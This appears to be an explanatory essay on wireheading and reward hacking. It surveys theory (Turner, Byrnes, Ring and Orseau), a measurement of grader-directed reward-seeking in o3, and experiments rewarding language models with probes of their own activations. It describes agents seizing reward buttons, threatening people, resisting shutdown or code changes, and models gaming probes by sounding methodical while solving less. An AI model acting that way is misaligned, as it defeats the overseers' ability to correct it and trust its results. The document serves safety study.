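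They also tested the scheme on a toy problem with twenty states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions. The sensor could be accurate, reverse the sign of every reward, always report −3, or always report the maximum of 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the consistency test restricted the other agent to states in which the sensor was accurate.

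The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences of actions for later work. The scheme also requires the two sets of beliefs to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter achieved this in the toy problem by using two well-chosen states known to be free of tampering. For an agent acting in the real world, someone would have to find such states and make sure they were enough. Even then, the theorem only removes the agent's incentive to tamper. The agent could still damage its sensor by accident, and people could tamper with it.

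### Turner's objection

These repairs assume that an ordinary reward learner would wirehead. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes this for agents trained with methods such as REINFORCE. These methods don't require the agent to consult a prediction of reward when it chooses an action, so even after long training it may not choose the action with the highest predicted reward.

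Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the signal updates the network. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the routines that led the robot to do this. The robot later learns that the button causes these updates, and can predict that pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again. But training has strengthened the robot's interest in trash, and that prediction gives it no reason to press the button.

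A robot that already cares about putting trash away may even have a reason to refuse to press the button. It can foresee that repeated pressing would make it care about the button instead, leaving the trash on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for a similar reason. This suggests keeping the button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing would do, just as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

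Turner argues that training selects for seeking anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for seeking reward itself. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward. On this argument, the fact that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward does not show that it will eventually produce agents that pursue reward.

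Turner's argument shows that training on reward does not by definition produce a reward maximiser, but one could still emerge in several ways. An agent may happen to think about reward just before receiving it, and training would then strengthen those thoughts. Training on a broad range of tasks could have the same effect, because thoughts about reward might help with every task, while a routine for picking up trash helps with only one. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but doubts that people will build anything like it.

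### Agents that plan by learned desires

Turner's essay mainly concerns agents whose algorithms include no explicit planning. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers agents that do plan. Such an agent has a model of the world and a learned sense of how desirable the things in it are, and it chooses plans that lead to what it finds desirable. A separate learning process compares the reward the agent receives with the reward it expected, and edits the agent's desires to reduce the difference. Byrnes thinks human brains work in roughly this way.

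The agent can't use its reward function to evaluate imagined events. It has to judge plans by desires it formed from past experience, so it generally doesn't plan for the reward signal itself. It could come to desire the signal if it learns that the signal exists and the learning process assigns that concept some of the credit for a reward. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward, other things equal, from a strong one, in which it wants only reward. On this view, most people have at most the weak kind.

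The order in which an agent learns things affects what it comes to want. Suppose a child has learned that candy brings 10 units of reward. The next time the child eats candy, the reward matches the prediction, so there is no error and the child's desires don't change. Years later the child learns that a certain signal in the brain accompanies every piece of candy. This new concept predicts the reward equally well, but there is no remaining error to make it desirable. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". Timing may also keep the signal from becoming desirable, because if credit goes mainly to things that come slightly before a reward, the signal arrives too late to get much of it.

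Neither effect guarantees safety. Byrnes also considers that learning may favour explanations that are simple functions of the senses, which could work for or against the reward signal. For artificial agents, Byrnes suggests finding the concept of the reward signal in the agent's world model and fixing its desirability at neutral. This would require a much better understanding of the agent's internal concepts than the learning process provides.

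### Does self-knowledge make the switch attractive?

Byrnes returned to the question in 2025, in the comments on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post criticising a proposal by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton for AI systems that learn mostly from their own experience. Byrnes imagined an agent that receives a reward whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. The agent would probably come to want the button pressed, and would seize the button if it could. But it would not necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even though that would produce the same reward.

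A commenter thought this balance was too delicate. A very simple agent might be happy to watch videos of someone pressing the button. A smarter one would care about the real button. A slightly smarter one would realise that a wire connects the button to its own reward circuit, and would start to care about the circuit. It would take great precision to make an agent clever enough to be useful but not clever enough to discover the circuit.

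Byrnes replied that knowing how a reward works is different from wanting it, and gave a personal example of being reasonably intelligent but not wanting to take addictive drugs. The agent might understand wires perfectly well and use similar buttons in its own projects, but it would decide whether to short the wire based on its existing desires, which concern the button. If it shorted the wire even once, the reward would change its desires and make it want to do so again. Byrnes therefore agreed that wireheading is an attractor, a state that an agent tends to stay in once it enters, but argued that understanding this doesn't make an agent enter it.

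The commenter instead took people's reluctance to take drugs as a sign that evolution may have given them their attachment to the real world, and that learning from reward within a single lifetime might not have been enough. If so, an artificial agent that learned only from its own rewards would lack this protection. Byrnes thinks that evolution works partly by shaping the reward function, for instance by making heights frightening, and that people learn the rest within their lifetimes.

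Byrnes's argument is stronger on the narrower point, because the commenter never explains how knowing about the wire would make an agent want it. The drug example is less convincing. Plenty of people know what addictive drugs do and take them anyway. People also have many desires that could outweigh an interest in reward, while an agent trained for a single purpose might have few.

Even if Byrnes is right, the agent could be dangerous. An agent that only wants someone to press the button might threaten people to make them press it.

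### Where the disagreement lies

Specifying how an agent chooses and whether it still learns from what it does resolves much of the dispute. The forum essay *two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents whose training ends before people use them from those that, like humans, learn continually. This distinction matters most after an agent's first contact with the switch.

| How the agent chooses | Before it has pressed the switch | After a press, if learning continues | After a press, if learning has ended |
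|---|---|---|---|
| By highest predicted reward | Presses once it is confident enough that the switch works | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |
| By habits that past reward built | Presses only by chance or for another reason | Tends to press more often | Has no stronger habit of pressing than before |
| By plans for things it has learned to desire | May foresee the effect and refuse | Comes to desire pressing | Has the same desires as before |

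An agent that acts on habit is therefore safe only as long as it never presses the switch during training. Over 10,000 training steps, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the switch at each step has about a 1% chance of ever pressing it. If the chance at each step is one in a thousand, the agent will almost certainly press it, about ten times on average. The rats found their levers by accident, and a random policy in Metoyer's simulated rooms would have pressed the reset dozens of times per episode. Turner's argument helps little when the switch is this easy to find.

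Whether planning helps or harms depends on what the agent plans for. An agent that cares about trash can foresee that a switch would change its desires and avoid it, but an agent that maximises predicted reward can use the same foresight to seek out a switch it has never touched. Knowing that an agent is intelligent or that it plans is therefore not enough to predict whether it will use the switch.

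Language models complicate the case for safe ignorance because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay does not analyse the effect of this earlier training. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores one possible consequence in a mathematical toy model that compares reasoning about reward with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if reasoning about reward was rare at the start.

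The best evidence so far from a large model comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during capabilities training that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.

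The researchers then compared how often the two copies used list comprehensions. If one copy used them 70% of the time and the other 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 percentage points. This gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. In a separate test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

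To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to exploit its rewards. The gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pay more attention to what it thinks its grader rewards. It weakens the hope that trained models will have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a model that writes its loops to please a grader has still written the program, and has not touched the reward signal. The test also doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. So it doesn't establish that o3 would choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, which is how Turner defines a reward optimiser.

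### What a wireheaded agent does next

An agent that has set its reward to the maximum might do nothing further, because nothing it could achieve in the world would increase its reward. This hypothetical AI that "bricks" itself would be useless but fairly harmless. The prediction changes if the agent cares about future reward and someone might switch the signal off.

Ring and Orseau studied agents whose code the environment can read and rewrite. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always sets its own input to zero. An ideal reward-seeker gets the full reward at every step as long as its code is unchanged. Maximising reward therefore means preventing changes to its code, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. This result holds strictly only for an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau expect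 a learning agent to approach the same behaviour.

Whether a wireheaded agent stays idle or defends itself can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 per day, expects a 1% chance each day that someone will disconnect it for good, and can remove this risk by giving up one day's reward.

| Days of future reward it counts | Expected reward if it does nothing | Reward if it removes the risk |
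|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 9.5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | about 99 | 999 |

The agent that counts only ten days leaves the threat alone, but the one that counts a thousand has a strong reason to act. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker might not have to give up the day's reward, because it can program its box and act in the world at the same time. It also keeps its view of the world, since it has to fake only the reward and not its other observations. They note that this makes it unlike a human drug user, whose reasoning suffers.

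The choice is harder for goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they have to replace what they see with invented observations and so can't watch for danger while they use the box. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use it, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Even an agent that wants only to survive will stop exploring if it learns that exploring could get its code changed, and it might then appear inactive until someone tried to unplug it.

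An agent that depends on people for its reward might work well for a long time before it takes control of that reward. In the 2025 exchange, Byrnes compares a reward button to an addictive drug that only one person knows how to make. The user could promise to press the button once the agent had earned a billion dollars, and wait until the money was in the bank. Keeping the button in a guarded underground bunker would make the arrangement last longer. Byrnes expects the arrangement to fail once the agent can seize the button, and the agent would then start building defences around it.

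However, seizing the button wouldn't prove that an agent was wireheading. Quintin Pope, a researcher quoted in Turner's essay, points out that an agent might take control of the button just to stop others from using it to change its values. The robot that cares about trash would have this motive too. An observer would have to see whether the robot then pressed the button repeatedly or locked it away and went back to picking up trash.

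## Two ways training can raise an internal reward

When a language model's reward is based on a measurement of its own activations, training can raise the reward in two ways. It can change which answers the model gives, or it can change the activations measured when the model gives the same answers. Both are possible because the same weights determine the answers and the activations. The model may therefore not have to behave differently to get more reward, unlike the wireheading agents in theoretical work, which raise their reward by taking an action such as pressing a switch.

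### The gradient of an internal reward

Let π(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y, and let r(y) be the reading for that answer. The expected reward J is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all answers. If π and r both depend on θ, the product rule of calculus gives

∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇r(y)

Since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, this is the same as

∇J = E[r · ∇log π] + E[∇r]

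where E is the average over the model's own answers. The choice term, E[r · ∇log π], is the REINFORCE update without its baseline, and it makes answers with high readings more likely. The reading term, E[∇r], raises the readings of answers the model already gives. It would be there even if the model could give only one answer.

*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) already adds the reading term to a general learning algorithm and cites work on such rewards from as early as 1990.

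The reading term can be useful. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to grade text from 0 to 9. The main part of the reward is minus the squared difference between the correct score and the average score the model would give. If the model's average is 4 and the correct score is 5, the reading term moves the average towards 5, where the reward is highest. A probe's reading has no correct value to stop at, so the reading term pushes it as high as it can.

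### Two behaviours and a shared offset

Suppose a model has two behaviours. A solves the task and reads 0.8, while B does not solve it and reads 0.5. One weight, w, sets the probability p of choosing A through the logistic function, and p starts at 50%. Another weight, c, starts at 0 and adds the same offset to both readings. The expected reward is then

J = 0.5 + 0.3p + c

The gradient on w is p(1 − p) × 0.3, or 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The gradient on c is 1, over thirteen times larger. After one update with a learning rate of 0.1, the model chooses A 50.2% of the time, and both readings have risen by 0.1. The average reading has gone from 0.65 to about 0.75, which would look like rapid progress to anyone watching only the reward, but more than 99% of that rise comes from the offset.

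The factor of thirteen depends on how strongly each weight acts. If a unit of c moved the readings by only 0.05, its gradient would be smaller than the gradient on w. A real network also has no single weight for the offset. But only the gradient on the choice shrinks as the model settles on an answer. The gradient on w falls to 0.003 once the model chooses A 99% of the time.

Many probes end in a logistic function, which keeps the reading between 0 and 1. The offset then can't raise the readings without limit, but it can squeeze them together near 1. Adding 3 to both scores before the logistic function would turn 0.8 into 0.988 and 0.5 into 0.953. The gap falls from 0.3 to 0.035, and the gradient on the choice falls from 0.075 to about 0.009, so training pushes the model much less strongly toward solving the task.

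The reading term vanishes for some internal rewards. If the reward is the log-probability of the model's own answer, the reading term is E[∇log π], which equals Σ ∇π. This is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and it is zero because that sum is always 1. Tang and Munos (2025) rely on this fact in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The reading term may not vanish when the reward is a probe's reading, because the model may be able to raise that reading for every answer at once.

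### What ordinary training leaves out

Standard policy-gradient training uses only the choice term. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) derives the gradient by assuming that only the policy depends on θ. Zhang and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting ∇r to zero. In code, the programmer "detaches" the reward, so the learning rule treats it as a constant.

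Detaching stops training from directly changing the offset. If every reading rises by c, the choice term changes by c · E[∇log π], which is zero. But Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that detaching does not freeze the reader, because each update still changes the activations that the reader reads.

Suppose each unit increase in w also raises both readings by 0.2. A detached update with a learning rate of 1 increases w by 0.075, which raises the probability of A from 50% to 51.9%. The better choices add about 0.006 to the average reading, and the side effect adds 0.015. If the side effect had the opposite sign, the average reading would fall even though the model had improved. A side effect that favours one answer is more serious, because training responds to differences between readings. If the update raised B's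 reading above A's, later updates would teach the model to choose B.

Activations drift during reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked sparse autoencoder features, which are directions found by splitting a network's activations into separately interpretable parts. By the end of training, the overlap between the model's active features and the original model's had fallen from 100% to about 72%. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 in the early layers and 0.060 in the last layer measured, so the activations a probe reads near the output may be less stable. Keeping the probe's weights fixed doesn't prevent this drift. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe's scores fell for harmful and harmless answers alike, until it no longer flagged the harmful ones.

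### Reading from a frozen copy

The designer can instead keep a copy of the original model, feed it each answer the current model writes, and read the copy's activations. The same answer then always gets the same reading.

| Where the reward comes from | Does training push readings up directly? | Can the reading of the same answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| The current model, with gradients through the score | Yes | Yes |
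| The current model, with the score detached | No | Yes, as a side effect |
| A frozen copy | No | No |

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy of the model partly to make their probes harder to evade. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) computes a reward from internal summaries of the prompt and response, and compares taking them from a frozen copy with taking them from the model as it changes. On a separate test of response quality, the trained model won 90.8% of comparisons when the reward used the frozen copy's summaries and 87.1% when it used the changing model's. The frozen copy took no extra memory, because this kind of training usually keeps one anyway.

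For the model in training, though, the reward is now r = f(outcome), as with any frozen judge. The reading measures the old model's internal response to an answer, which may differ from the new model's. *EDIT* (2026) checks for such a difference in a model trained to grade exam answers, where the reward uses a frozen copy's estimate of the right mark at each step of the reasoning. On 200 test answers, the trained model's estimates stayed very close to the copy's, so in that case the frozen reading still described the new model fairly well.

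### A useless answer with a high reading

The choice term can go wrong even when the reader is frozen. Suppose a third behaviour, C, is useless but gets a reading of 0.95. At first, the model chooses C once in 1,000 times and splits the rest equally between A and B. The policy with the highest expected reward always chooses C.

Designers commonly add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy π moves away from its starting point π₀. Training then maximises

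E[r] − β · E[log(π / π₀)]

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. C is therefore (0.001 / 0.4995) · exp(0.15 / β) times as likely as A. At β = 0.1 that is about 0.009, and at β = 0.01 it is about 6,500.

| Penalty weight β | A (useful) | B | C (useless, high reading) | Average reading |
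|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 57.4% | 42.5% | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 95.9% | 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 21.6% | under 0.1% | 78.4% | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.95 |

As the penalty weakens, the average reading keeps rising, but the useful behaviour collapses between β = 0.05 and β = 0.02. This is decoupling, and it happens without any change to the reader.

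C overtakes A when β falls below 0.15 / ln(0.4995 / 0.001), or about 0.024. If C's starting probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the threshold would be about 0.011, so making the bad answer a thousand times rarer only about halves the penalty needed to keep it less likely than A.

The table shows where training would end up, but a run can reinforce C only if it samples it. With 64 answers sampled per update, that would happen about once every 16 updates at first. Fel and colleagues saw something like C when they trained models on a harmfulness score read from a frozen copy. With long enough training, the answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were unhelpful.

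#### When the penalty is weaker than it looks

A KL penalty restrains the policy only relative to its reference. Suppose β is 0.1, but the designer makes the new policy the reference after each round. Each full round multiplies the odds of C over A by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. After five rounds, C is 3.6 times as likely as A, the same ratio that training with a fixed reference and a β of 0.02 would produce.

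He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a reward that changes with the policy. The model gets a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the most common of its own sampled answers, and 0 otherwise. They assume that the most common answer never changes and that each update makes the model more likely to give it. They conclude that, under these assumptions, the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it is correct.

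The code can also enforce a different penalty from the intended one. Tang and Munos found that several popular open-source projects estimate the KL penalty from samples and then differentiate the estimate. With the simplest estimate, the average gradient is zero, so there is no penalty. Another common estimate penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, E₀[log(π₀ / π)], where E₀ averages over the starting policy's answers. This mainly discourages the model from abandoning old answers and does little to stop it from adopting rare ones. Under their formula for this case, with β = 0.1, the best policy chooses C about 56% of the time, compared with 0.8% under the intended penalty.

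Even a correct penalty may not be enough if the reader sometimes makes huge errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. When large errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty can bring arbitrarily high usefulness. A probe that can't read above 1 avoids the huge errors, but this favourable result still doesn't apply to the A, B, C example, because usefulness has a ceiling there.

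### When a proxy reward stays useful

An internal reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They prove that when policies can choose actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The result still holds when the set includes only policies that score nearly as high as possible.

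Let the true reward be 1 for A and 0 for B and C. With only A and B available, the proxy is unhackable, since choosing A more often always raises both the proxy and the true reward. Now suppose C is also available, but with a proxy reward of only 0.6. Among the three policies that always choose the same option, the proxy never reverses the true reward's ranking, though it places C above B when their true rewards are equal. But a policy that chooses B 90% of the time and A 10% of the time has a proxy reward of 0.53 and a true reward of 0.1. Always choosing C raises the proxy reward to 0.6 and lowers the true reward to 0, so the proxy is hackable.

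Yet this proxy would probably do no harm, because the policy with the highest reading always chooses A. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They also prove that any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This result is of little help with language models, because their answer probabilities can vary continuously and so their possible policies don't form a finite set.

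#### Correlation at the start of training

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a looser standard in *Correlated Proxies*. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and call it hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. A policy trained to maximise average speed makes cars block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving but leaves the cars on the ramps stuck.

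When the reader scores C at 0.95, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.996 at the start of training. The proxy is still hackable, because the policy that maximises it never chooses A. A high correlation shows that the reader works on the answers the model gives now, and C is too rare among those answers to affect the correlation much.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain over the base policy:

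true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

Here ρ is the correlation, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the base policy. For single answers, χ² is Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1, which grows very quickly when a rare answer becomes common.

For the policy at β = 0.1 in the table, χ² is 0.86, and the bound guarantees that A's share rises by at least 41 percentage points. The actual rise is 44.5 points. At β = 0.01, χ² is about 999 and the bound is −50 points, so it rules out nothing. A's share falls by almost 50 points.

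This suggests penalising √χ² instead of the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both on a language model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The true score was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them was small compared with the variation between runs. In tasks with many steps, it mattered more whether the penalty covered the situations a policy reached as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes in dose led to very different blood sugar levels, and penalising only the change in actions gave no improvement over the base policy.

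Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward consistent with the measured correlation. Their tighter bound guarantees a gain of 44.5 points in the β = 0.1 case, which matches the actual gain. The bound can be this exact because this case has only three behaviours, while a language model has vastly more.

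#### What the theorems require of a reader

These results assume that the proxy is a fixed function, but a reader on a changing model isn't fixed. If a shared offset raises every reading by 0.1 and behaviour stays the same, the 0.1 counts as a real gain in Laidlaw's formula, which then wrongly implies that A's share has risen by at least 33 percentage points. This error can't occur with a frozen copy.

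The bounds also require that the trained policy never does anything the base policy would never do. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation puts no limit on how bad such actions could be. Rare actions cause a similar problem in practice, because the designer has to estimate the correlation from a sample. If the designer checks 200 answers from the starting model, there is an 82% chance that none of them is C. Among A and B alone, the correlation is exactly 1, so the χ² term disappears and the formula appears to allow unlimited training on the reading. The designer would therefore have to look for answers like C deliberately, or keep checking the true task score as training makes those answers more common.

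## Language models trained on readings of their own activations

Experiments on language models have produced both outcomes that theory allows. In the most successful experiment, a model rewarded using probes of its activations made fewer false claims and got better at correcting them. In the clearest failure, a probe's reading rose to 0.99 out of 1 while the model's score on arithmetic problems fell by almost half. The experiments differ in what they measure in the activations, which copy of the model the activations come from, and whether the reward also includes a separate check of the model's work.

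### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model states as fact. Checking a claim takes a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat millions of times during training. Instead, they had a checker with web search label a large set of examples once, trained probes to predict its labels, and used the probes' outputs as the reward.

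The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. It wrote about 77,000 long answers to factual questions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted about five million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up. Gemini found support for 65% of the claims, marked 23% as unsupported, and could not determine whether the rest were supported.

Two probes trained on this material flag doubtful claims. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that it is false. If that estimate reaches 0.7, Gemma gets a separate prompt about the claim and must maintain, correct or retract it. Before training, only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections of unsupported claims fixed the error, although 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing.

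Two more probes, trained on graded examples of these responses, supply the reward.

| What the model writes about a flagged claim | Reward |
|---|---|
| Something unreadable or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Something vague, or an action other than the one it announced | 0 |
| A specific correction | The correction probe's estimate that the error is fixed, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| A specific retraction | The retraction probe's estimate, reduced by an adjustable amount and multiplied by 0.65 |

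Retracting a claim is easier to learn than correcting it, so the adjustable amount steers the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. After 60 training steps, the model retracted about half of the false claims that the probes detected, but it corrected fewer than 3% of them. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

During training, all four probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. After training, the researchers normally ran the probes on the trained model.

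#### Where the 58% comes from

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but the trained model achieves this only with the probes running. The original Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained model made 15.8 without the probes, a 10% reduction. When the probes flagged claims as it wrote and its corrections went straight into the text, it made 9.6, a further reduction of 35 percentage points. The model seems to become more careful once its corrections appear in the text. The last 13 points come from corrections and retractions that resolved some of the remaining false claims.

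For this result, the model wrote 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim, and the probes helped choose the best. With a single candidate, the reduction was about 57% by the paper's figures, so the extra candidates added little. The untrained Gemma, with the same probes and a single candidate, had a reduction of about 31%. Training on the probes' readings therefore added about 26 percentage points, and the other 31 or so came from flagging claims and inserting the responses.

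When the researchers trained Gemma to copy the labelled corrections and retractions instead of rewarding it, the reduction was smaller, at 39% in a single run.

#### What the probes saved

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches would have cost $344,064 for the same number of responses, or about 90 times as much.

That comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked each of the five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same fee of $35 per thousand searches, and assuming one search per request, labelling would cost roughly $58,000. The saving on a single training run would then be closer to sixfold, although the probes can be reused in later runs.

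#### Checks for decoupling

Gemini graded the results using web search, because a rising probe score would not show that the model had improved. With a single candidate response, the model fixed or correctly retracted 52% of the false claims that were caught, up from 17%. Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so its systematic mistakes could have affected both the reward and the test. To guard against this, the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand.

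They also checked whether the trained model was using shortcuts to appear more accurate. It had not simply become vaguer, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time, which is close to chance. Its largest drop on ten standard benchmarks was two points. The reward probes selected equally good responses whether they read the trained model's activations or the original's, so training had not made the probes less reliable.

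Training made the model worse at keeping true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. There was about one such claim per answer. The untrained model left these claims alone in 38% of cases, but the trained model almost never did. The model was rewarded only for correcting or retracting claims, so it learned to do one or the other whenever the probes flagged something. The 58% figure already subtracts this damage.

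In about 3% of answers, the model made a mistaken correction early on that disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model discussed it, then wrote that it had never heard of it, and kept alternating between the two.

### Rewarding a model for writing useful exercises

The method has also succeeded on a different task. Language models learn little from exercises that they always or never solve, but measuring an exercise's difficulty requires a model to attempt it several times. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict difficulty from the activations of a frozen copy of the model that writes the exercises. For mathematics and small programming puzzles, they counted an exercise as useful if another model, the solver, succeeded in one to three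 of eight attempts.

Exercises that failed a validity check, for example because their code didn't run, received a fixed penalty. Valid ones received the probe's score. The researchers then tested the result by running the real solver on new exercises, without using the probe. The share of useful programming puzzles rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a small solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a larger one. On a harder task, planting bugs in real software for another model to repair, the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8% to 19.6%.

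The model also drifted towards writing about one topic when a single probe supplied the reward. This is a mild form of the problem of useless answers with high readings, because each exercise might be useful but a thousand similar ones are less so. Training several probes and using only the lowest of their scores as the reward reduced the drift, and the share of useful exercises still rose by 86% relative to the untrained model.

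A probe needed more than high accuracy to be a good reward. A probe can classify old examples correctly but give nearly the same score to everything the current model writes, which leaves the model almost no differences in reward to learn from. Wolf and colleagues therefore also measured how much the reward varied across the model's own output before training.

### When the reading rises and the work gets worse

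The clearest failure comes from a Stanford course project on a model with only half a billion parameters. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly, so the researchers could compare the probe's reading with whether the answer was actually correct throughout.

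The probe read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, just before it answered. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the probe scored the correct one higher about 98% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 finished attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles with the highest probe scores, it was right 98% of the time.

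The researchers then used the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 training steps, that score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the checking program's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The two scores moved roughly together for the first 30 steps, so a short trial would have looked safe. A second run, which started from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning on the puzzle, went wrong almost immediately, and its accuracy on new puzzles fell from 29% to 7%.

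The model in that second run had learned to sound methodical. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven signs of orderly reasoning, such as numbered steps and the phrase "let me". In a model trained from the same starting point on the checking program's score, 15% of answers had at least three signs, and answers with more signs were more often correct. In the model trained on the probe's score, every answer had at least three, and the number of signs had almost no connection with correctness. For example, when asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, this model wrote that it would analyse the problem step by step, but it wrongly used 97 twice.

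This is decoupling without disengagement. The model kept attempting puzzles and wrote orderly explanations, but the arithmetic no longer mattered to its reward.

The researchers call the copy of the model that the probe read "frozen", but they reloaded it from the latest version of the model each round, so its activations could drift along with the model. A copy that stayed fixed would have prevented this drift, but it might well have rewarded the same orderly style, because the probe had associated that style with correct answers from the start.

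#### Hidden states without a trained probe

*Learning from Within*, a master's thesis from Munich (Hajrullahu, 2025), used a formula instead of a trained probe. The formula produced a signal from how a model's hidden states, the activations passed from layer to layer, changed as it worked through a problem. In ordinary training with correct answers as the reward, stronger signals correlated with correct answers, especially in larger models. When the signal was the only reward, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters lost accuracy so quickly that Hajrullahu stopped their runs early. A 7-billion-parameter model finished training but made no stable gain.

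Part of this fall may be an artefact of the grading. The software looked for answers in a particular format, and the new reward did not encourage the models to keep using it. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong because the software could not read them. The thesis is therefore better evidence that the reward failed to keep the models doing the task than that they lost the ability to reason.

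### Keeping the real reward

The same Stanford probe did no such damage when Yeung and Ramaswamy kept the checking program in the reward, multiplying its score by the probe's. The program gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so even a perfect probe reading can't raise that answer's reward above 0.1. Training on the combined score started from the same model as the run that ended at 7% and reached 61% on a similar set of puzzles. Training on the program's score alone reached 58%, and the difference was not significant in the more cautious of their two analyses.

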